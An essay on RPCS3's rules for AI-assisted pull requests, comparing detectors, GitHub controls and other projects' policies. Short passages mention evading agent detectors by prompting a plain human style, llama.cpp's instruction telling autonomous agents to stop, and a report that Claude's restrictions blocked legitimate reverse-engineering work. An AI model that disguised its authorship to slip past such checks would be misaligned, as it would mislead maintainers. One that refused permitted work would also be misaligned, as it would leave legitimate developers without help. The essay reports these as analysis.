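Detectors do better when they can use the text around the code. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, used features such as the length of commit messages and the layout of PR descriptions to tell five coding agents apart, with an F1 score of 97.2%. The study included no human PRs, so the score doesn't measure how well the method would distinguish an agent from a person. The method identified only 57% of Claude Code's PRs.

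Ghaleb's paper advised maintainers to look for the "bullet-heavy descriptions" of Cursor, one of the agents. His follow-up, *AgenTag* (2026), found that Cursor used the fewest bullet points of the five. The first model had learned that bullet points helped to identify Cursor, but not that their absence was the clue, so a maintainer who followed the original advice would have suspected the wrong PRs.

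*AgenTag* compared 33,580 agent-written PRs with about 6,400 human ones. The full detector scored 0.89, compared with 0.85 using the title and description alone and 0.65 using the code alone. Ghaleb also tested the text-only version on projects left out of its training data, using only projects that had both kinds of PR, and it still scored 0.81.

This kind of detector therefore mostly identifies who wrote the description. It could easily flag someone who wrote all their own code but asked an LLM to write the description in better English, as many Godot contributors said they had. It might also miss an LLM's code if the person who pasted it in described it in two sentences of their own. Ghaleb acknowledges that people could also evade detection by telling their agent to write in a plain, human style.

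Agents' habits also change. When Ghaleb trained on earlier PRs and tested on later ones, the average score for naming the right agent dropped from 0.805 to 0.749, even though the data covered only seven months of 2025. The system could often recognise that a PR came from an agent it had never seen, but he recommends using that result for "triage rather than adjudication". For RPCS3, this would mean checking a flagged PR more carefully or asking its author a question, not banning the author on that basis alone.

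### How many of the accused would be innocent

Suppose RPCS3 receives 1,000 PRs without a disclosure, and 300 of them contain AI code. A detector flags 90% of those 300 and 10% of the other 700. That makes 270 PRs flagged correctly and 70 flagged wrongly, so about 21% of the flagged PRs contain no AI code.

In general, if *b* is the share of PRs with AI code (the base rate), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the innocent share of the accused is *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *db*]. With *d* fixed at 90%, it varies like this:

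| PRs with AI code | 1% false positives | 10% false positives | 23% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 68% | 83% |
| 30% | 3% | 21% | 37% |
| 80% | 0.3% | 3% | 6% |

A false-positive rate of 10% is realistic for a good detector. One version of Ghaleb's detector rated 10.5% of the supposedly human PRs as more likely than not written by an agent, although almost a fifth of those openly showed signs of AI. The 23% column matches the rate of the detector that Orel and colleagues trained on varied code. Nobody has measured the false-positive rate of RPCS3's maintainers. It may well be close to zero for absurdly bad code and much higher for mediocre code.

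The share of PRs that involve AI matters just as much, and it is also unknown for RPCS3. Hora and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly 30% of GitHub had adopted coding agents by early 2026, though this seems to count projects, not PRs. De Icaza estimates that about 80% of the PRs he receives involve AI. If that is typical, most accusations would be correct. But a maintainer who assumed that every PR involved AI would also be right 80% of the time, and the detector would still accuse one in ten of the people who hadn't used AI.

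Waiting for a second offence before banning someone reduces wrongful bans. If a ban required two flagged PRs and the mistakes were independent, the false-positive rate would fall from 10% to 1% and the detection rate from 90% to 81%. At a base rate of 30%, only about 3% of the people banned would be innocent. In reality, the mistakes aren't independent, because someone whose style resembles an LLM's will probably write the next PR in the same style.

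In these figures, anyone who used AI counts as guilty. But RPCS3's disclosure rule, read literally, covers only PRs that agents or automated tools open, so some people correctly flagged for using AI may not have broken it.

Even without a ban, wrongly labelling a PR as AI-written can make reviewers less willing to accept it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Roy, 2026) reports a survey of 239 people with code-review experience, 65% of whom had less initial trust in AI-written PRs. If they still had doubts after reviewing a PR, 44% of respondents would block it if it was AI-written, compared with 19% if it was human-written.

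### What RPCS3 threatens to do

The README contains two penalties. Under one, maintainers "may" close a PR without review if it lacks the required disclosure, but they can also choose to review it. Closing the PR doesn't stop the contributor from sending another.

The README says a ban "will" follow "repeated violations". The team doesn't say how many violations lead to a ban, how long it lasts or how to appeal. The warning is in the paragraph about untested slop, before the one about disclosure, so repeated slop clearly counts, and repeated failure to disclose probably does too. A single undisclosed PR should not lead to a ban under these rules, however bad it is.

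The team's post on X sounded stricter because they threatened bans there without mentioning repeat offenses. The README is the fairer standard for contributors because it came later and they see it when they visit the project. However, the team never publicly withdrew the threat.

Because detection is unreliable, closing a PR is a more suitable penalty than a ban. An honest contributor whose PR is closed by mistake can explain how they wrote the code and ask for another look, but after a ban they can't comment on the PR at all.

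### What a ban on GitHub does

According to GitHub's *Blocking a user from your organization*, a blocked user can't open issues or PRs in the organisation's repositories, comment there, or fork its code on GitHub. The block can be permanent or last for a set time, and GitHub notifies the user only if the person imposing it chooses to send a message. A blocked user can still download RPCS3's public code and change it on their own computer.

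GitHub also stops counting the user's contributions to the organisation's projects. That could hurt someone who sends PRs to impress employers, and in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, Neil (2026) suspects that many people who send AI-generated PRs have this motive.

Getting around a ban is easy. GitHub's terms of service allow each person only one free personal account, but a banned person can open another with just a valid email address, and giving a real name is optional. RPCS3's maintainers would struggle to prove that the two accounts belong to the same person. They could distrust all new accounts, but many genuine newcomers also have new accounts.

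A ban therefore hurts someone with a ten-year-old account in their own name much more than someone using a throwaway. The person with the older account is also more likely to be an honest contributor whom the team has misjudged.

### Measures that cost newcomers little

Projects have tried or discussed many alternatives to bans. Hora and colleagues list ten kinds of countermeasure in projects' AI policies, but say their effect on legitimate contributors is still unclear. No study seems to have measured whether any of them reduces slop.

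Caps on open PRs have the most support from people who have used them. Since June 2026, GitHub has let maintainers limit how many PRs anyone without write access can have open at once (GitHub, *Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). A person who reaches the limit has to close a PR or get one merged before opening another. Maintainers can exempt people they trust, and drafts don't count. Apache DataFusion, a database query engine, introduced limits after some contributors sent at least ten PRs in a day (Lamb, *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, 2026).

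GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* quotes maintainers of three projects who welcomed the feature. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT said it had "helped us want to review pull requests again". These comments are evidence that the limits make maintainers' work more bearable, but GitHub was promoting its own product and gave no before-and-after figures.

A cap wouldn't affect an honest newcomer with one patch, and it would stop anyone from flooding RPCS3 with slop. It would do little about more typical cases, because the median author in Raskin and colleagues' sample of slop PRs had sent only one. It also wouldn't stop people who send one PR to each of hundreds of projects, a problem GitHub says it is exploring.

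Hora and colleagues describe another approach that takes little effort, used by the JavaScript testing tool Vitest. Its maintainers label PRs that seem to involve no human as "maybe automated", and these close after three days unless a real person responds. Someone whose PR is labeled by mistake only has to reply, provided they see the message in time. An agent could reply too, but asking how the contributor tested the patch would make bluffing harder.

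Asking questions also fits what reviewers want. In a survey of 239 practitioners used in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Roy, 2026), respondents cared more about whether a newcomer visibly took part in the review than about profile reputation alone. A first-time contributor can take part without any GitHub history.

### Mandatory tests

RPCS3 could require newcomers to include an automated test with each patch, and check that the test runs the changed code. For a simple function, this would take an honest contributor perhaps an extra hour or two. The test would still be useful after the merge, whoever wrote the patch.

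But a coding agent can also write the test and keep changing the patch until it passes. If RPCS3 ran every attempt on its own servers, the sender would use up the project's computing time instead of its reviewers' time. GitHub already limits this by requiring a maintainer to approve automated runs for first-time contributors (GitHub, 2021), but then someone has to look at the PR before the tests can filter it.

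Many of RPCS3's bugs appear only when somebody plays a game on particular hardware. A newcomer who fixed flickering shadows on a Mac might be unable to write an automated test for the fix, even after checking it thoroughly. Requiring tests would make sense for small functions, but it would be unfair to require them for every change.

### Shared strikes and Ghostty's list

A reader of GamingOnLinux proposed a three-strike system across open-source projects. The first slop PR would bring a warning, the second a red flag and the third a ban from opening PRs. Each project could opt out. The reader admitted that a new account is trivial to create, but thought the system would deter people who want to build a reputation.

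Another reader objected that such systems end up banning potentially serious developers, because one maintainer's bad decision follows a person everywhere. The arithmetic supports this worry. Suppose an honest person sends 20 PRs to various projects, and each has a 10% chance of earning a false strike. If strikes never expire and the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting at least three is about 32%. At a 5% chance per PR, it is still about 8%. Active contributors would be most at risk, since every PR is another chance for a mistake.

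Ghostty, an open-source terminal program, already has a similar rule. Under its AI policy, quoted by Hora and colleagues, people who produce bad contributions that are clearly AI will go on a "public denouncement list". The list blocks their future contributions, and other projects may use it too.

Vouch, the software behind it, also lets maintainers vouch for contributors. A newcomer to Ghostty has to introduce themselves in a short message that AI didn't write, and Ghostty automatically closes their PRs until a maintainer vouches for them. Even people who had contributed before the system began had to go through this process. Projects can choose to trust each other's lists of vouched and denounced users, and a denouncement can include a public reason, such as "Submitted AI slop".

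Vouching is a better answer to throwaway accounts than banning, because a new account starts with no permission to contribute. An honest newcomer has to send one message and wait, which is reasonable for a large patch but a nuisance for a two-line fix. The denouncement list is harder to justify. It adds little protection where unvouched people can't contribute anyway, and a mistaken entry could embarrass someone in front of employers and other projects. Vouch's developers still call it experimental and give no figures on how well it works.

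### Closing the door to outsiders

GitHub introduced its strongest controls in February 2026, after public discussion of what Techopedia calls an AI "kill switch". According to GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026), maintainers can turn off pull requests or let only collaborators with write access open them. In June, GitHub added a similar restriction for issues.

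Hora and colleagues report that PocketBase, a small database server, restricted PRs to existing collaborators because of "recent LLM spam". According to *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026), projects such as tldraw refuse all outside PRs, partly because AI usually writes them, and their maintainers prefer to use their own agents.

One critic quoted in Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026) called the February settings "anti-OSS" (hostile to open-source software). The critic wanted GitHub to detect agents' PRs and let projects block only those. That would depend on the same unreliable detection, and GitHub's mistakes would affect newcomers to every project that turned the feature on.

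GitHub plans to let people exceed its caps automatically based on account age, membership of an organisation or a PR the project has already merged. This would save maintainers from keeping lists of trusted people by hand, but genuine newcomers would usually still be capped, and a careless person with an old account could get through.

Restricting PRs to collaborators is the only measure that needs no study to show it stops slop PRs from strangers, because strangers can't open any. For RPCS3, it would also shut out a Mac owner with a tested fix, unless a maintainer agreed to submit it. Restricting issues as well would be worse, because the README asks people who don't code to help by reporting bugs.

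## Stricter and looser rules in other projects

PPSSPP, an emulator for Sony's PlayStation Portable, has the rules most like RPCS3's. Its developers adopted them on May 11, 2026, the same day RPCS3 announced its own. They describe them on PPSSPP's policy page as a "shortened and slightly more permissive version" of RPCS3's.

PPSSPP made the rule more permissive mainly by adding the word "coding". RPCS3 permits AI for "research and reverse engineering purposes", and PPSSPP permits it for "research, coding and reverse engineering purposes". PPSSPP's wording therefore makes explicit that an LLM may write code, which RPCS3 contributors have to infer.

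The next two sentences, about understanding the code and communicating personally, are almost identical in both policies. PPSSPP's developers have just permitted AI coding, so their requirement that code come from a person can only be meant to exclude unsupervised agents. This only weakly supports reading RPCS3's rule the same way, because different people wrote the two policies.

PPSSPP's developers cut RPCS3's paragraph about slop, including the threat of a ban and the request to respect everyone's time. They can still block people, as any GitHub project can, but they don't warn contributors about it. They also don't complain about bad PRs in their policy, so they may have had less reason to threaten bans.

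PPSSPP's rules keep the disclosure sentence, which still doesn't cover people who open their own PRs. This gap matters more at PPSSPP because the project explicitly allows contributors to have an LLM write a whole function, and those who open the PR themselves can do so without disclosing it.

Both projects may close a PR without review if it lacks a required disclosure, but PPSSPP's developers promise to comment on it. A comment takes a maintainer a few seconds and tells an honest contributor what they forgot, so RPCS3's developers could easily make the same promise.

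### Godot's human-authored code

Godot, the free game engine whose maintainers complained about AI PRs in February, has gone much further than RPCS3. Its *Pull request rules and guidelines* previously discouraged AI, prohibited contributions made entirely by AI and required disclosure. The rules also asked people to submit only code they understood, but they were looser than RPCS3's in that anyone who didn't fully understand their code could still submit it if they admitted this in the PR and tested the code rigorously.

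Godot's team announced stricter rules on June 30, 2026, according to Outlook Respawn (2026). The project now requires all code to be "human authored" and limits AI to menial work such as code completion or find and replace. People who use AI to help write code must still disclose it. The rules also ban AI-generated text in conversations with maintainers, but permit machine translation if a person wrote the original. RPCS3's README doesn't specify whether such translation is allowed.

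Godot prohibits "substantial" AI-generated code, and Hora and colleagues quote its definition. Maintainers consider the amount of code, its complexity, the area of the codebase, the contributor's experience with Godot and the risk of merging it. They presume anything under 15 lines trivial "unless otherwise shown", so a ten-line change to a delicate part of the engine could still count as substantial. The 15-line threshold would be a poor guide for RPCS3, where one wrong line in the SPU recompiler could break many games, but the other factors would work well.

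Godot automatically bans contributors from its repository for using autonomous agents or vibe coding, and was already doing so before the announcement. RPCS3 threatens a ban only for repeated violations. Godot's penalty is easy to defend for an agent that openly runs its own account. It is riskier for vibe coding, because maintainers usually see only the finished code and have to guess whether anyone read it before submitting it.

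Another new rule requires contributors with three or fewer merged PRs to get a maintainer's explicit permission before submitting a new feature or a significant refactoring, whether or not they use AI. They can still fix bugs and improve the documentation without permission. Maintainers can enforce this by counting merged PRs, so they don't have to guess whether someone used AI or accuse anyone of it. The rule might not help RPCS3 much, though, because many of the macOS PRs its team complained about were presumably attempted bug fixes, which the rule allows.

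The Godot team gives two main reasons for its changes. The first is a shortage of reviewers, which RPCS3 also faces. The second is that volunteers put up with the tedium of reviewing partly because their advice might help a newcomer become a maintainer, and they find it demoralizing when that advice goes to a machine.

The team adds that LLMs can't learn from specific feedback. This is a good argument against autonomous agents, although a project can write some lessons into an instruction file for the next agent. The argument is weaker against a person who uses an LLM and learns from the review. The team seems to doubt that there are many such people, since it doesn't trust heavy AI users to understand their code well enough to fix it.

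Some projects protect beginners' chances to learn with a narrower rule. Hora and colleagues list two policy changes that forbid AI only on issues that are labelled as easy and come with instructions. An experienced contributor could still use an agent on a hard bug.

### Zig's complete ban

The programming language Zig has one of the strictest policies on LLMs. Zig's *Code of Conduct* forbids LLM-generated code and prose, including paraphrased LLM output. Contributors may not use an LLM to correct their spelling, translate a message or find a bug. They may not brainstorm with a chatbot and share the results, even in their own words. They also may not talk about chatbots at all in the project's spaces.

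People who don't write English can post in their own language and let readers translate it with any tool. This rule is stricter for writers than Godot's, but maintainers don't have to work out whether a fluent message is a translation or something an LLM made up.

Zig's code of conduct also forbids publicly accusing someone of violating it. Anyone who suspects an LLM wrote a PR is supposed to report it privately to one of two people paid by the Zig Software Foundation. This spares wrongly suspected contributors a public argument, a protection they don't have under Ghostty's public denouncement list.

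de Deyne (2026), in *Zig's anti-LLM contribution policy*, passes on the reasoning behind the ban. Zig's core team treats each contributor as an investment, and reviews PRs mainly to help people become "trusted and prolific over time". Getting new code is secondary.

If the purpose of review is to train contributors, better models don't weaken the case for a ban. RPCS3's team objected to untested code that didn't work, so much of its complaint would disappear if strangers' agents sent working patches. Zig's team would still spend time reviewing such patches without training anyone.

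de Deyne doubts that such a policy makes sense for most projects, but thinks it suits a programming language, where changes need deliberate intent and deep knowledge. An emulator is different in a way that favours permitting AI. There is a right answer to how a PlayStation 3 behaves, and a contributor can test a patch against it, while nobody can test whether a language should have a certain feature. On the other hand, RPCS3 also depends on a few experts and will need new ones eventually, so it has some reason to care about training people too.

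The ban can also keep useful code out of Zig. Bun, a program for running JavaScript, was written in Zig and had its own fork of the language. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. Willison (2026) recounts that Bun's developers made Bun compile four times faster by changing the fork, but said they didn't plan to offer the change to Zig because of its ban on LLM-written contributions. A Zig core contributor explained why the team wouldn't have accepted that patch anyway, which makes the example less telling.

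### Judging the contribution instead of the tool

Python, another programming language, takes nearly the opposite approach. The acceptable uses in its *Guidelines for using AI tools* include understanding existing code, supplementing a contributor's knowledge when writing code or tests, and writing comments, especially in a second language. Hora and colleagues note that disclosure is appreciated but not required.

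Python's maintainers may close any PR that isn't useful or productive, "regardless of whether AI tools were used or not", and may block someone who repeatedly opens such PRs. They therefore don't have to prove that an LLM wrote anything. RPCS3's maintainers could have adopted the same rule and avoided the question of how they recognise slop. But reviewers would have lost the information that disclosures give them, unless the project also kept its disclosure requirement.

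Under Python's rule, maintainers could also block a beginner who writes several bad patches by hand. That seems harsh, but maintainers can use their judgement, and a beginner can slow down after the first warning.

A few projects are looser still. Under Gemini Voyager's policy, one of those that Hora and colleagues collected, contributors don't need to understand every line their agent generates, which contradicts RPCS3's central rule. Plate, a toolkit for building text editors, welcomes vibe-coded PRs and asks for the prompts or session logs if possible. A maintainer who fixes bugs by giving an agent new instructions might find those logs more useful than an explanation of the code.

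### How common each rule is

The best figures on AI policies come from a September 2026 study by Hora and colleagues. They searched the 2,000 most-starred GitHub repositories that had at least 100 commits and some activity in 2026. They found 33 with dedicated files such as "AI_POLICY.md". Searching contribution guidelines for terms such as "LLM" gave 317 candidates, of which 228 contained real policies. Searching the instruction files for coding agents for the word "policy" gave 118 candidates, of which 34 contained real policies.

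After removing overlaps, the researchers had 245 repositories with policies. They added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, including the Linux kernel and Zig, for a total of 281. The three researchers each classified a third of the policies. To check consistency, two researchers independently classified the same 30 policies on six questions and agreed on 162 of the 180 answers, or 90%.

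Of the 281 policies, 76.2% permit AI in code contributions, another 7.1% encourage it, and 14.9% forbid it. Bans on AI in every kind of contribution, like Zig's, make up 5.3% of the policies. The researchers classed 67.3% of the policies as requiring high human involvement, meaning that contributors must do things like review, understand or test their work.

RPCS3's rules compare with the rest as follows:

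| Measure | Share of policies | RPCS3 |
|---|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI in code | 83.3% | Probably, though the README doesn't mention writing code |
| Requires high human involvement | 67.3% | Yes |
| Requires disclosure | 48.8% | Yes, at least for PRs that agents open |
| Makes the contributor accountable | 43.4% | Yes, if that is what "own" means |
| Forbids AI in communication | 27.8% | Only for agents acting autonomously |
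| Has rules on AI in issues, bug reports or security reports | 31.3% | Nothing specific |

RPCS3 is therefore well within the mainstream, although headlines made it sound like an outlier. The most common kind of policy, found in 35 projects, covers code, human involvement, disclosure and accountability. RPCS3's policy covers all of these plus communication, where its rule is milder than many. The maintainers of DuckDB, a database program, want people to write every comment and may hide those they believe AI wrote, while RPCS3's wording can be read as allowing someone to draft a reply with an LLM and check it.

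Hora and colleagues also counted 188 measures against slop. The most common was closing PRs with little or no review (91), followed by banning or blocking users (39) and disallowing autonomous agents (26). RPCS3 uses all three. The others were much rarer:

- restricting new or outside contributors (9)
- requiring approval before someone opens a PR (6)
- adding instructions for agents (4)
- labelling suspect PRs (4)
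- limiting the number of PRs (3)
- refusing PRs altogether (3)
- publicly denouncing people (3)

The paper gives these as shares of the 188 measures, so its figure of 20.8% for bans overstates how many projects threaten them. If each policy counts once, the share is about 14%. RPCS3's threat to ban people is therefore unusual, but it isn't especially harsh compared with similar threats, and at least two projects are stricter. OBS Studio, a program for recording and streaming video, says that low-effort or incorrect AI submissions may lead to a ban, without requiring a second offence. The Python library Requests permanently bans accounts that behave like bots, even if they belong to people.

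In their instructions for agents, the developers of llama.cpp, a program for running LLMs, tell any fully autonomous agent to stop and remove the project from its list of targets. An agent might well obey, and including the instruction takes little effort. RPCS3's README is written for people, although an agent preparing a PR may read it too.

### What the figures leave out

The 83.3% is a share of policies, and the researchers found policies in only about 12% of the 2,000 repositories. Projects that have had trouble with AI PRs are probably more likely to write rules, so those without rules may have had less trouble or may be handling PRs case by case.

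The researchers also didn't search README files, so they would have missed RPCS3's "AI Use" section even if the emulator was among the 2,000 repositories. They presumably missed similar policies too. They chose the extra 36 projects for being well known, so that group doesn't represent open source in general. The study covers written rules, and the researchers leave whether anyone follows them to future work.

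They suggest that projects aren't becoming more restrictive, because 78% of the 118 policies in their earlier study, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, were permissive. The comparison is unreliable because the earlier study sorted policies by whether they welcomed, permitted or discouraged AI, while the later one asked whether they forbade it. A policy that discourages AI without forbidding it could therefore have counted as restrictive in the earlier study and permissive in the later one.

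The history of 92 dedicated policy files, which the researchers drew from the 10,000 most popular repositories, is a better guide to change. Projects created 8 of these files in 2025 and 84 in 2026. About half have since been revised, typically growing from 45 lines to 50. Of the 31 revisions with a clear explanation, 8 tightened quality controls, 7 dealt with disclosure, and only 3 restricted AI use further. Maintainers seem to be putting more effort into setting conditions for AI use than into banning it. One project in the wider set replaced a prohibition with guidance for agents.

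There is a little evidence about the effects of AI policies. Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich studied 385 of them and found, according to a summary by Hora and colleagues, that after projects adopted policies, maintainers became more engaged, contributors disclosed AI use more often and review discussions became richer. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that slop decreased.

### PlayStation 5 emulation

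Some emulation projects have developed with few rules of this kind. Fenlon describes PlayStation 5 emulation in October 2026 as the first emulation field to begin in the era of coding agents, without "mature, organized projects with established safeguards" to handle the newcomers. KytyPS5 and SharpEmu had hundreds of forks, and AnyPS5, a newer project, already had more than 275.

One member of the community's Discord estimated that people using AI to fix particular games had made more than 500 builds. They wanted "leadership and a chain of command", and added that they, like everyone else, were a developer with AI. Another member complained that the changes were hard to merge and saw little guidance on what people should work on.

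RPCS3's rules wouldn't supply that guidance. They cover how contributors should behave once they have chosen something to fix, and invite anyone who is unsure to ask first. A young emulator with hundreds of eager Claude users probably also needs a list of useful tasks and someone with the authority to decide its design.

The number of forks doesn't prove failure. Fenlon points out that long-established emulators have thousands, many belonging to people who send their work back to the main project. AI also isn't the only reason for the rapid progress, as Fenlon mentions players' anger at Sony for ending its PC ports and planning to drop physical discs. So it is hard to say how much faster or slower the emulators would have improved under stricter rules.

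Some of the harm falls on ordinary users. YouTube channels advertise the game-specific builds with impressive frame rates, and people then ask in the help channel why the game runs at 3 frames per second for them. GamesRadar+'s *PS5 Linux dev abandons the project* quotes a developer who gave up working on Linux for the console and blamed "noobs using LLMs" for writing hacks they didn't understand.

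### Decompilation and hostile forks

Decompilation is a related hobby in which people reconstruct readable source code from a finished game, often to study it or make it run on a PC. Decompiling a moderately sized game used to take years. In October 2026 the site decomp.dev, which tracked these projects, announced it was closing. Its creator, known as Encounter, blamed AI's effect on the community.

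Encounter isn't against using AI. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes the announcement's view that AI can speed up the work significantly "with the right guidance, human input, and code reviews". Encounter objects to "hostile forks", in which someone copies an unfinished project, has an AI model "finish" it and releases the result, while contributing little or nothing to the people who did the earlier work. Others race to publish a barely working PC port before the original team is done.

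The site had shown each project's progress as a percentage to motivate people when every fraction of a percent took real effort. Encounter wrote that this had become a "hollow numbers game" for people who wanted to use a lot of AI and watch the percentage rise.

A high percentage also doesn't guarantee good work. Person warns that an AI-assisted decompilation can run without being accurate to the original code. This matters more to someone studying how the game works than to someone who only wants to play it. According to VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026), Encounter considered research the main purpose of decompilation and complained that people now used the word for any PC port.

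Some decompilation projects refused AI for legal or ethical reasons. Others used it themselves but didn't want "drive-by contributions" that nobody had checked, which is close to RPCS3's position. But a contribution policy only applies to people who want their code merged, so a ban wouldn't accomplish much against someone who makes a hostile fork and never opens a PR.

Forks can even reduce maintainers' work, since they don't have to review code that stays in a fork. If RPCS3's rules lead a Mac owner to keep a generated patch in a private copy, the team's macOS tester has one less PR to deal with. Other players won't get the patch, and whether that hurts or helps them depends on its quality. But the decompilers complained about losing collaborators and credit, and saving review time doesn't make up for those losses.

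AI companies can restrict this work too. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* reports that new restrictions on Claude have also affected legitimate developers and basic troubleshooting. If the restrictions extend to emulator work, contributors may have trouble using Claude for reverse engineering, one of the two uses of AI that RPCS3's README explicitly permits.
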